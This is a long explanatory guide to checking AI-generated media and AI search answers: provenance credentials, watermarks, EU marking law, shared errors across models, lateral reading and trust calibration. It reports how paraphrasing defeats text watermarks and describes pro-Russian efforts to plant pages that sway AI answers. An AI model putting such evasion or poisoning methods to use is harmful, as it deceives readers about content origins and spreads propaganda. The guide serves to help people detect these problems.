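| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | Survives | Survives | Matches |
| A site strips the metadata | Lost | Survives | Matches |
| A site recompresses it | Lost, or reads as "modified" | Usually survives | Usually matches |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | Usually matches |
| Heavy editing or deliberate removal | Lost | May fail | May fail |
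| An AI system describes it in words | Lost | Lost | No match |

In October 2026, Google opened its SynthID watermark detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it works. A user signs in, uploads an image, video or sound file, and gets one of two results. "Watermark detected" means that an AI model using SynthID probably made or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means that the detector found no clear signal, which can happen because heavy editing damaged the mark or because the file came from a company other than Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Kakao.

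In an October 2025 paper, Google researchers reported that a version of their detector for partner companies detected 99.72% of marked images under the worst alterations they tested and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. Google gives no such figure for the public site. A detector can find only the marks that companies add, and many companies add none. Before the EU's marking rules applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues found adequate watermarking in only 38% of the AI image generators they surveyed.

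### Watermarks in text

Developers hide a watermark in text through the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model writes one word at a time and often has several that would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally settles the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the previous few words settle it instead. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone who has the secret key can test how well the words fit it.

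Xiang Li, first author of the paper on OpenAI's watermark, gives a simplified example in an interview with Fan (樊, 2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Two words are equally likely, and the key raises the chance of one of them to 70%. In unmarked text, about half of such choices would fit the key by chance. In a passage with 10 of these choices, about 7 would fit if the text is marked and about 5 if it is not, a difference that chance often produces. With 200 choices, the numbers are about 140 and 100, and chance almost never produces a gap that large. Detection therefore works better on longer text. It works poorly on exact material such as code or names, because after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*" only one next word is right.

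OpenAI released its version, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, the detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and 80% of 200-token ones, Fan reports. A token is a word or piece of a word, and many AI Overviews are shorter than 200 tokens. Editing reduces detection more than short length does. In a test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

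Those rates affect how likely a flag is to be right. Suppose an editor tests 2,000 articles, of which an OpenAI model wrote 100. If nobody has edited the AI articles, the detector finds 92 of them and wrongly flags 19 of the other 1,900, so 83% of the flags are right. If someone has replaced a quarter of the words in each AI article, the detector finds only 17 and still wrongly flags 19, so fewer than half of the flags are right.

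A correct flag shows only that a particular company's model was probably involved. Anthropic says that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and can't show that a person or another company's model wrote something. Readers of an AI Overview already know that an AI system wrote it. A text watermark would be more useful on the pages the Overview draws on, but most readers have no way to check for one. OpenAI is limiting its text detector to researchers at first, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), and Anthropic had only promised a detection service when it described its method in August.

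### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A file can carry both a valid credential that mentions only human editing and a watermark that marks it as AI-made. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen without anyone forging a signature. The C2PA standard doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture, and signature-checking software doesn't look at the pixels. When the researchers submitted one AI-generated picture to a public verifier with two different credentials, the verifier described it as AI-generated in one case and human-edited in the other, although the watermark was present both times.

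They propose reading both signals together and flagging any file whose watermark indicates AI but whose credential doesn't mention AI. To test this, they made 500 AI images and put each through seven treatments, producing 3,500 test images. Of these, 1,500 had no signals, only a watermark, or a watermark with an accurate credential. The other 2,000 had contradictory signals, and three quarters of those had first been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified every image correctly.

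The watermark consisted of 256 bits, each a zero or a one, and the detector counted how many matched in each image. An unmarked image matches about half of the bits by chance, so the researchers set the detection threshold at 75%. Even the most damaged marked image matched on 90%.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had added both signals themselves and only had to read them back. They used a single, unusually durable watermark. If someone removes the watermark, nothing contradicts the misleading credential. The test also included no genuine photographs, so it didn't measure how often the method would wrongly cast doubt on one.

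The homeowner can apply the same idea by running the snow photograph through a credential verifier and then Google's detector. A detected watermark should outweigh a credential that doesn't mention AI, since the signer may have left that out. But the watermark doesn't prove that the scene is invented, because someone may have used an AI tool only to remove a dustbin from the background.

### How few files carry a record

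IPTC's Metawatch survey collects images from news sites around the world and looks for credentials. In July 2026 it found them on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen were valid, one file had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, Adobe three, the design company Canva two, and IPTC four, all on its own website. None of the signers was a camera maker or a newspaper.

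So few images are signed that a missing credential is almost no evidence of a fake. If 1,000 of 10,000 news images are fake and 0.22% of the genuine ones carry a credential, about 20 genuine images have one. Even on the generous assumption that no fake has one, that leaves 8,980 genuine and 1,000 fake images without a credential. The chance that an image without a credential is fake is then 10.02%, up from 10% before checking. A missing credential would be much stronger evidence if most genuine images carried one.

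| Genuine photographs with a credential | Genuine photographs without one | Chance that an image without one is fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.22% | 8,980 | 10.02% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 18% |
| 90% | 900 | 53% |
| 99% | 90 | 92% |

Some fakes now carry credentials, because OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach them to images that their AI tools generate. If AI images carry credentials more often than photographs do, a missing credential is weak evidence that a picture is real.

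A missing signature would mean more if the publisher signs everything. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast, so an unsigned clip said to come from it is worth checking. But someone may have copied the clip through an app that strips metadata, so the sensible next step is to compare the clip with the broadcast on the broadcaster's own site.

Labels on social media are an unreliable substitute. For a test published in March 2026, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, created more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. In an earlier round in October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts. Every platform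 except Instagram had improved since then.

Many of the failures occurred because platforms and AI companies used different methods. In a commentary on the test, IPTC (2026) explains that Meta recorded AI origin in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA credential. LinkedIn reads only the credential, and Instagram apparently reads only the metadata field. Pinterest checked both but missed Google's more complex credential. The large companies that made these files want platforms to recognise their output, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for fakes by people who choose tools that add no marks.

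### What European law now requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required AI-generated content to be marked since 2 August 2026. In *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) describes what it requires of providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems, must mark images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable form and make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use such systems, must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

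For systems already on the market, the marking duty began on 2 December 2026. *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), published that day in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, notes that the law prescribes no particular technique, so a provider may use metadata, a watermark or something else. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small firms.

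The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply. It has one section on marking and another on visible labels, with an optional EU icon. About 190 organisations signed it, according to Anthropic. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the Commission and the board of national regulators judged the code adequate in July, though signing it does not conclusively prove that a company complies. Reed Smith also lists a deadline of 2 February 2027 for providers to make watermark detection work across systems. That could spare readers from trying one company's detector after another.

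Under the code, marks should be effective, reliable and hard to lose, as far as the technology allows. This is harder to achieve with text. Existing techniques for marking text are promising, according to a study that the European Commission (2026) published in May. The study assessed them partly on how hard their marks are to learn and forge, since someone who could imitate a company's pattern could make human writing appear to come from the company's model.

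Several kinds of content can go unlabelled under the rules. A newspaper can publish AI-written text on public affairs without a visible notice if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, although the AI provider must still have marked the text. According to Reed Smith, the Commission's guidelines of 20 July exclude translations, source code, short outputs and messages between machines from the marking duty. Companies may mark more than the rules require, and Anthropic says it watermarks Claude's translations. Deepfakes from before 2 August 2026 need no label.

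The guidelines also don't treat a platform as a deployer if it only distributes what other people upload. Instagram's low score in Indicator's test would therefore not by itself mean that it had breached the duty to label deepfakes. The Commission encourages platforms to keep labels visible, but Article 50 puts the duty to label an uploaded deepfake on whoever made it.

### Why a credential stops at the file

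Suppose the snow photograph and the field-trial report both carry trusted credentials, and an AI system reads them and writes "Heat pumps work well at −20°C." Neither signature covers that new sentence, because the hash in each credential covers only the bytes of one file. The watermark in a photograph doesn't carry over to a description of it either. The system can misstate a signed report as easily as an unsigned one.

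The company that runs the system could sign the answer, since the C2PA standard now covers text. The signature would prove that the company's system produced these words and that nobody has changed them since. That would help a homeowner who wants to complain about an answer the system no longer gives, because anyone can fake a screenshot. It would not show whether the answer matches its sources.

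Signed source pages would help more with that. If the organisation behind the field trial signed its report, the AI system could confirm that it had the original, rather than an altered copy from another site, before reading it. A dated signature would also show which version the system had read, which matters for pages that change often, such as weather forecasts. And a program could search the signed text for the exact words of each quotation.

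A claim-level record would connect each statement in the answer to its evidence. For the claim "Heat pumps cut heating bills by 18%", it could store the passage the system used, the page's signature, and the time of retrieval. The homeowner would see that the passage reads "energy use fell by 18%, bills by 6%" without searching the report. A model's own account of how it used its sources may be a justification after the fact, but a signed passage at least shows that the cited words exist.

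Even so, the system could attach a passage it never used, or leave out the paragraph about insulation. A signature also can't show whether a passage supports a claim, so someone would still have to check the answer claim by claim.

### The privacy objection

Details about when, where and with which device someone took a picture can identify that person, which can be dangerous for people who film soldiers or police. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that C2PA acknowledges such risks in its own study of possible harms, including loss of control over personal information, misuse of the system by governments, and suppression of speech. The standard lets people remove some statements from a record but not others, and according to the study, removed information may still be accessible in some cases. If people opt out altogether, others may trust their material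 less because it has no credential.

IPTC replies that nobody has to put identifying details into a record. A witness can give footage to a news organisation, which checks it, removes the existing record and signs the file under its own name. IPTC recommends that publishers strip and re-sign files this way until more editing tools can reliably remove individual statements from a record. It quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, on the limit of such arrangements: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity."

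The reply works for a witness who can reach a newsroom and trusts it. The public then relies on the newsroom's word instead of the camera's record, which is roughly how news photography has always worked. A witness who posts the footage directly gets no such protection, and IPTC may make matters worse for that person, because it wants the absence of a credential to become "signal enough to indicate that content might not be trustworthy." At 0.22% coverage, that rule would cast doubt on almost every genuine news photograph. If coverage reached 99%, the inference would be reasonable, but the few people with good reason to leave no record would find it much harder to be believed.

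## Cross-checking with sources that do not share the same errors

A figure can be wrong even when an answer matches its cited page word for word and the page carries a valid credential. To discover the error, the homeowner needs another source. A second AI assistant is the quickest one to consult, but its agreement should be less reassuring if the two assistants tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a second opinion is worth

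Suppose the homeowner asks whether a heat pump would cost less to run than the gas boiler. Before asking, they consider yes and no equally likely. Assistant A and Assistant B each answer questions like this correctly 90% of the time. After A answers, the homeowner can be 90% confident in the answer, and then B gives the same answer.

If their errors are independent, B is wrong 10% of the time whether or not A is wrong. Both are then right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Since A and B agree, one of those cases must hold, and the chance that they are right is:

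0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 98.8%

Now suppose that when A is wrong, B repeats the error 60% of the time. Both are then wrong on 6% of questions. B's own error rate is still 10%, so B alone is wrong on another 4%, and both are right on 86%:

0.86 / (0.86 + 0.06) ≈ 93.5%

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | B repeats 60% of A's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
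| A and B disagree | 180 | 80 |
| A's 100 errors that B exposes by disagreeing | 90 | 40 |
| Confidence when A and B agree | 98.8% | 93.5% |

With shared errors, agreement adds 3.5 percentage points to A's 90%, instead of 8.8. Disagreement also becomes rarer. It is often the more useful result, because it puts the homeowner back at even odds and gives them a good reason to open the sources. If B always gave the same answer as A, checking B would add nothing. A user might not notice the overlap, since two apps with different names can run on the same model.

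Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between two assistants' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the assistants always fail together. The example with shared errors implies a correlation of about 0.56, which is rather high compared with what researchers have measured.

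### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a separate set of questions, most with ten options, they compared 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

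Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The example uses a different quantity, the assumed probability that B is wrong when A is. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong assistants always give the same answer.

They also found that models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So switching to a more accurate assistant should reduce errors, but checking its answers with a second assistant may be less likely to expose those that remain.

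Panels of models show the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), by a researcher at Apple, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

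At that correlation, adding more models would never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. Still, with a correlation of 0.39, agreement in the two-assistant example would give about 95% confidence.

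Choosing assistants from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one measure and from 0.42 to 0.35 by another. In the homeowner's case, the larger reduction would raise confidence in an answer after two assistants agree from 95.2% to 96.1%. The rate at which both models accepted the same false claim barely changed, because it also depends on how often each model is wrong. These measurements come from the models' internal activity, but errors in their written answers were correlated to a similar degree.

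Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of competition mathematics problems. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2%. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the 17. Such mistakes could also inflate the figures of Kim and colleagues, since good models would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong. Among graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7%.

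Asking the same assistant again is even weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which people asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hard science questions fifty times each. On 77% of the questions, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, but repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

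Different models can even invent the same things. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code that AI systems wrote in Rust, a programming language in which programs often rely on ready-made modules. It found that 55% of the nonexistent modules the systems recommended came from more than one model. If a programmer had asked a second assistant whether such a module was a sensible choice, it might well have said yes.

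Asking the opposite question catches some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a person can see this without knowing which is true. The homeowner can try this in two separate chats, asking in one whether the heat pump would cost less to run and in the other whether the boiler would. In the models' written answers, 30% to 78% of shared errors came with such a contradiction. This check would have missed the rest, because those answers were consistent.

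### Different pages can carry the same error

Most of these tests measured what models answer without searching the web. An assistant that searches could be more independent if it reads different pages. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources that several systems used for 11,000 real search queries. Among each system's 100 most-cited domains, GPT-4o-mini with web search had a 24% overlap with Google's AI Overviews and a 25% overlap with Google's ordinary results. Overviews and ordinary results had a 68% overlap with each other.

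The 24% figure is a Jaccard index, which is the number of domains on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so about 39 of the 100 domains on each list were the same. The researchers used a small, old model through OpenAI's programming interface, so the ChatGPT app may cite a different mix of domains today.

Citation lists with little overlap can still depend on the same source, and the domains alone don't show whether they do. Suppose the field trial's press office wrongly announced an 18% cut in bills, when 18% was the cut in energy use. A newspaper prints the figure, and a council's advice page copies it from the newspaper. If Assistant A cites only the newspaper and Assistant B cites only the council, their citation lists have nothing in common, but both repeat the press office's error.

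Even if the pages are correct, both assistants might misread the same confusing table. Or they might read different studies that share a flaw, such as two trials that both recruited owners of well-insulated houses.

Wikipedia was the most-cited domain in all three systems, appearing for 81% of queries in Google's ordinary results, 49% with GPT search and 28% in Overviews. Huang and colleagues also found that the AI answers took more of their content from Wikipedia than its share of citations suggested, and less from social media, even when they cited it. Two answers with different links may therefore still take much of their content from the same Wikipedia article.

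Two AI answers can even sound confident for the same reason. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT answered without searching, 1.5% when it searched, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. These figures don't show that the systems removed doubts their sources had expressed, because they compare kinds of answer with each other and not with the sources. But a homeowner who reads two confident answers shouldn't treat that confidence as evidence, since it may just be how AI search tends to write.

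### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers often leave a website soon after opening it and use new tabs to look up who runs it, who pays for it and what others have written about it. Researchers at Stanford call this lateral reading. In the researchers' earlier studies, dubious sites fooled historians and undergraduates far more easily than fact-checkers (Andrews, 2022, *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*). One of the researchers' examples is the International Life Sciences Institute, whose site presents it as a nonprofit that provides science to improve health, but a few seconds of searching shows that large food companies back it.

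Suppose the AI's answer to the homeowner cites a "heating advice institute" with a .org address, which anyone can buy. A search for the institute's name and "funding" might show that heat pump manufacturers fund it. Its advice could still be right, but it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of a manufacturer's brochure. A boiler maker's admission that heat pumps cost less to run would be stronger evidence, because the company has no incentive to favor heat pumps.

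An AI answer has no author whose reputation a reader could look up. The method still works on the sites it cites, and on a single claim that the reader takes out of the answer and searches for separately. Stanford now offers an hour-long school lesson on this, Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?*

The evidence that teaching lateral reading helps is mixed. In 2019, the Stanford researchers ran a randomised trial with about 500 students at six high schools in an American city. Half of the students had six 50-minute lessons. By the end of the semester, they had doubled their scores for spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the possible points. In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues put the effect of such lessons in earlier research at a modest 0.34 standard deviations.

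Their own trial, with 2,288 students in northern Italy, found no significant improvement. Classes watched a video of about 20 minutes, and students then judged Instagram posts about science on their phones. The video led a small group of students to read laterally, which improved their accuracy. A German trial with 2,666 adults found small gains right after the teaching. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports that two weeks later, all groups had improved, and the researchers could no longer distinguish those who had received the teaching from those who hadn't.

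Lateral reading probably works for people who do it, though those people may also be more careful in other ways. A short lesson doesn't make most people do it. None of these trials tested AI answers, which require an extra step before the reader sees a website.

Searching without thinking about sources can backfire. In the experiments reported in *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, encouraging people to search online made them more likely to believe both true and false news. One possible reason is that searching for the wording of a false story brings up more copies of it.

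### Tracing several reports back to one origin

A reader who finds the same figure on five pages needs to know how many people measured it. To find out, the reader can trace the figure on each page back to its source. If a newspaper credits "a recent trial" and a blog credits the newspaper, both got the figure from the same trial. The search ends at whoever measured the figure, saw the event or holds the record.

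Writers often don't say where they got their information, but if several pages have the same odd wording, rounded number or spelling mistake, they probably come from the same source. You can find the copies by searching for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks. Their dates suggest which came first, although publishers can change dates.

| Page | Where its figure comes from | Separate measurement? |
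| --- | --- | --- |
| Field trial report | Meters in 40 homes | Yes |
| Newspaper article | The trial's press release | No |
| Council advice page | The newspaper | No |
| Installer's brochure | No source, but the council's exact wording | Probably not |
| Energy regulator's statistics | Bills from several thousand homes | Yes |

The homeowner therefore has two measurements rather than five. A copy adds some evidence if a journalist rang the researchers and checked the figure, but a page rarely shows whether anyone did.

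Sometimes the report cited as the source of a claim doesn't exist. When asked whether Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there, Meta AI answered that the claim came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine had published no such report. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the story came from a video impersonating *Le Point*, which pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread. Counting those websites as separate sources would have made the story seem well supported, but a search of the magazine's own site would have turned up no such report.

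An assistant can do some of this tracing itself. When the testers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, it answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. An answer like this takes seconds to get and gives the reader a lead to check.

### How chatbots and search pages handled false stories

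Both examples come from a test that NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks falsehoods. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, along the lines of "Did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

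*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 responses (6.7%), while search pages failed 18 times out of 120 (15%).

The testers defined failure differently for search pages and chatbots. A search page failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one sound link among several false ones was enough to pass. The testers judged each chatbot answer on whether it opened by answering accurately or challenging the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources at some point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. They counted an answer that met all three criteria as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled".

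Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, so roughly 45 of the 180 answers fell short. The 12 counted as failures therefore seem to include only complete failures, and the other answers that fell short seem to have been muddled. For example, Meta AI's answer about the soldiers didn't warn until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. If muddled answers count as failures, chatbots failed about 25% of the time, more often than search pages did. But that comparison would be unfair to chatbots, because a search page passed if it had a single good link, which the reader might never open.

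The lead over search engines is also less certain than 300 results might suggest, because they all concern the same 15 stories. Yandex, a Russian company, supplied a quarter of the search pages, which may have increased the number of search failures. Still, the result is evidence against the fear that chatbots simply pass on whatever propaganda they find. NPR found that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results linked to them.

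Most of the 62 AI summaries that the search engines showed debunked the story, but they left it unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Microsoft's Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those didn't debunk the story. DuckDuckGo's results were in between.

Google disputed the test's method. Its spokesperson, Davis Thompson, said that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The objection about rarity is fair, because the test measured what happens when people ask about propaganda, not how often they do. The links are a weaker defense, since Pew found that people clicked links in AI summaries on only 1% of visits. Google also said it had already updated some of the responses,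 and the queries NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary, so nobody can now repeat the test exactly.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots with web search are a good place to start. Once the chatbot has answered, Caulfield recommends asking it to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them, which usually brings a better response. This sends the system back to the evidence, unlike treating a repeated answer as confirmation.

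The language of a question can also affect the answer. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models answered more positively about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. A bilingual reader can ask in both languages and treat a difference as a reason to check the sources, but matching answers from the same model are not independent confirmation.

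### Content planted to reach AI answers

The makers of the false *Le Point* video may have had only human viewers in mind, but others have openly targeted AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive with asylum in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that AI models favoured the West. He said that by spreading Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI." The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian commentary site, reports this from NewsGuard's work on Pravda, a network of websites that spreads such narratives. The remark is good evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the plan worked.

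In the 2026 test, a minority of answers failed to debunk false stories. When Claude, Anthropic's assistant, failed to debunk a story, its answers included state-aligned sources more often than when it succeeded. Those sources may have caused the failures, or there may have been few other sources on those stories. But every chatbot and Google's AI Overview corrected the premise when testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

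*These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a benchmark that the Estonian Language Institute released in June 2026 with government backing. The benchmark ranks dozens of models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics in Russia's strategic narratives. The ranking could help someone choose an assistant, but it can't show whether a particular answer relied on a planted page, and it reflects one government's view of what counts as propaganda.

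Topics with little coverage are the most vulnerable to planted pages. On a major news story, a planted page is one of hundreds, many of them written by reporters who were there. If only a few pages discuss a claim, retrieval may find nothing else. Abu-Fadel reports that when Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested models on false stories, the models rejected 93% of those that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may choose stories that already have more coverage, so their articles may not account for the whole difference.

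A second assistant is also least useful on such topics. If the homeowner asks about a heat pump that went on sale last month, every assistant will probably find the same few pages, written by the manufacturer and by shops that earn a commission. Any agreement between the assistants then comes from relying on the same pages. No independent evidence exists yet, so the homeowner should wait for a test or speak to someone who has the pump installed.

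AI search can sometimes help when sources are scarce, because it can search in languages the user doesn't read. Caulfield described a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it in English.

### Whether there will be sources left to check

Each of these checks depends on someone else publishing a reliable page, and AI answers may be reducing the visits that fund such pages. According to Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment and raised the share of searches ending without a click by 33%, while users reported no greater satisfaction.

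Evidence of harm to publishers is less direct. Xu and colleagues cite a study that estimates AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. In a survey of large publishers, the median decline in visits from Google Search was 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year earlier, and twice as many publishers reported declines as gains. Other changes to Google Search could have contributed to these declines. The most severe losses were at individual sites. Stereogum, a music site, blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after its traffic fell by 90%.

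Publishers with other income, such as subscriptions or public funding, can survive losing clicks. But at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry display advertising, which earns money only when people visit. Google still shows its own advertisements on search pages with an Overview. Regulators in the European Union and Britain have begun to examine how AI Overviews affect publishers.

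Losing traffic would hurt some sources more than others. A heat pump manufacturer publishes to sell heat pumps, and a government that spreads propaganda doesn't need advertising revenue, so both will keep publishing even if few people visit. An independent reviewer whose income depends on visits may stop. If reviewers close, more of the remaining pages will come from people with something to sell or promote, and a reader who compares them will find more agreement and less independent evidence.

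## Deciding how much to trust an answer and when to check it

Tracing one figure to whoever measured it can take longer than reading the answer that contains it, so nobody does it for every answer. A homeowner who asks an assistant twenty questions a week has to accept most of the replies unchecked. Which ones to check depends on how often the assistant gets that kind of question right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how long the check takes. People tend to misjudge how often the assistant is right, partly because links and labels affect their trust whether or not the answer is accurate.

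### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how often the system is right. The term comes from research on automated machinery, and *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) credits it to Lee and See. You can measure it by comparing people's confidence in answers with how often those answers are right. For example, the homeowner could rate their confidence in 50 answers as they arrive, then compare those ratings with which answers were correct.

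| Homeowner's confidence | Answers | Correct | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 20 points too trusting |
| 60% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 20 points too distrustful |

The homeowner trusted the wrong answers, even though their average confidence over all 50 (78%) was close to the share that were correct (74%). They may have done so because the first group of answers concerned heating and the second concerned tax.

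Many experiments measure what people do with an answer rather than how they feel about it. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and undue distrust means rejecting it when it is right. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, recommends measuring both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Someone who accepts everything scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. A single rate of agreement with the AI can't separate good judgement from bad, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds that studies often confuse the two.

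In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions with an AI answer to each. Half the AI answers were wrong, and people could follow links or search Google before deciding. Those who saw the plain answers accepted about 83% of the correct ones and 52% of the wrong ones, showing a little undue distrust and a lot of overreliance. Their final answers were right 66% of the time, but they rated their confidence in them at 4.25 out of 5.

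People also use systems they don't trust. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang watched 27 people look up health questions in 2024. Several relied on ChatGPT because it was fast and clear, even though they doubted its accuracy. A survey that measured only trust would not detect this kind of use.

### How links and highlighting change trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how presentation affects people's trust in the same text. In spring 2024, 4,927 US adults read answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants were told that AI had written the text. Others saw the same text as an ordinary search result and were told that AI had not written it. Further groups saw the AI answers with links, coloured highlighting or other additions. Everyone rated the answers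 on a seven-point scale.

| Change to the AI answer | Effect on trust, in points out of 7 |
| --- | --- |
| Presenting it as ordinary search | +0.04 |
| Adding links | +0.09 |
| Highlighting how certain each statement is | −0.16 |

All three effects are small. The first was not statistically significant under a stricter test, with a 27% chance of a difference that large arising by luck. The AI label made people less willing to share the text with a friend, and that result held up.

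Links raised trust even when they were bad. Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, and people trusted these answers about as much as those with sound links. Google's own answer on how governments fight inflation listed remedies for deflation (higher spending and lower taxes) and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links raised trust in that answer too.

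The highlighting marked statements in green when Google had found similar content elsewhere, and in orange when it had found conflicting content or none. Li and Aral's figures support their conclusion that highlighting lowers trust when the system's confidence is low, but not their conclusion that it also does so when confidence is high. No group saw green alone, and answers with both colours scored 0.34 points higher than answers with only orange. If about half of the highlighted answers had both colours and the rest had only orange, those with both scored almost the same as answers with no highlighting. People seem to have sensibly trusted answers less when they saw only orange, and to have hardly responded to the mixture.

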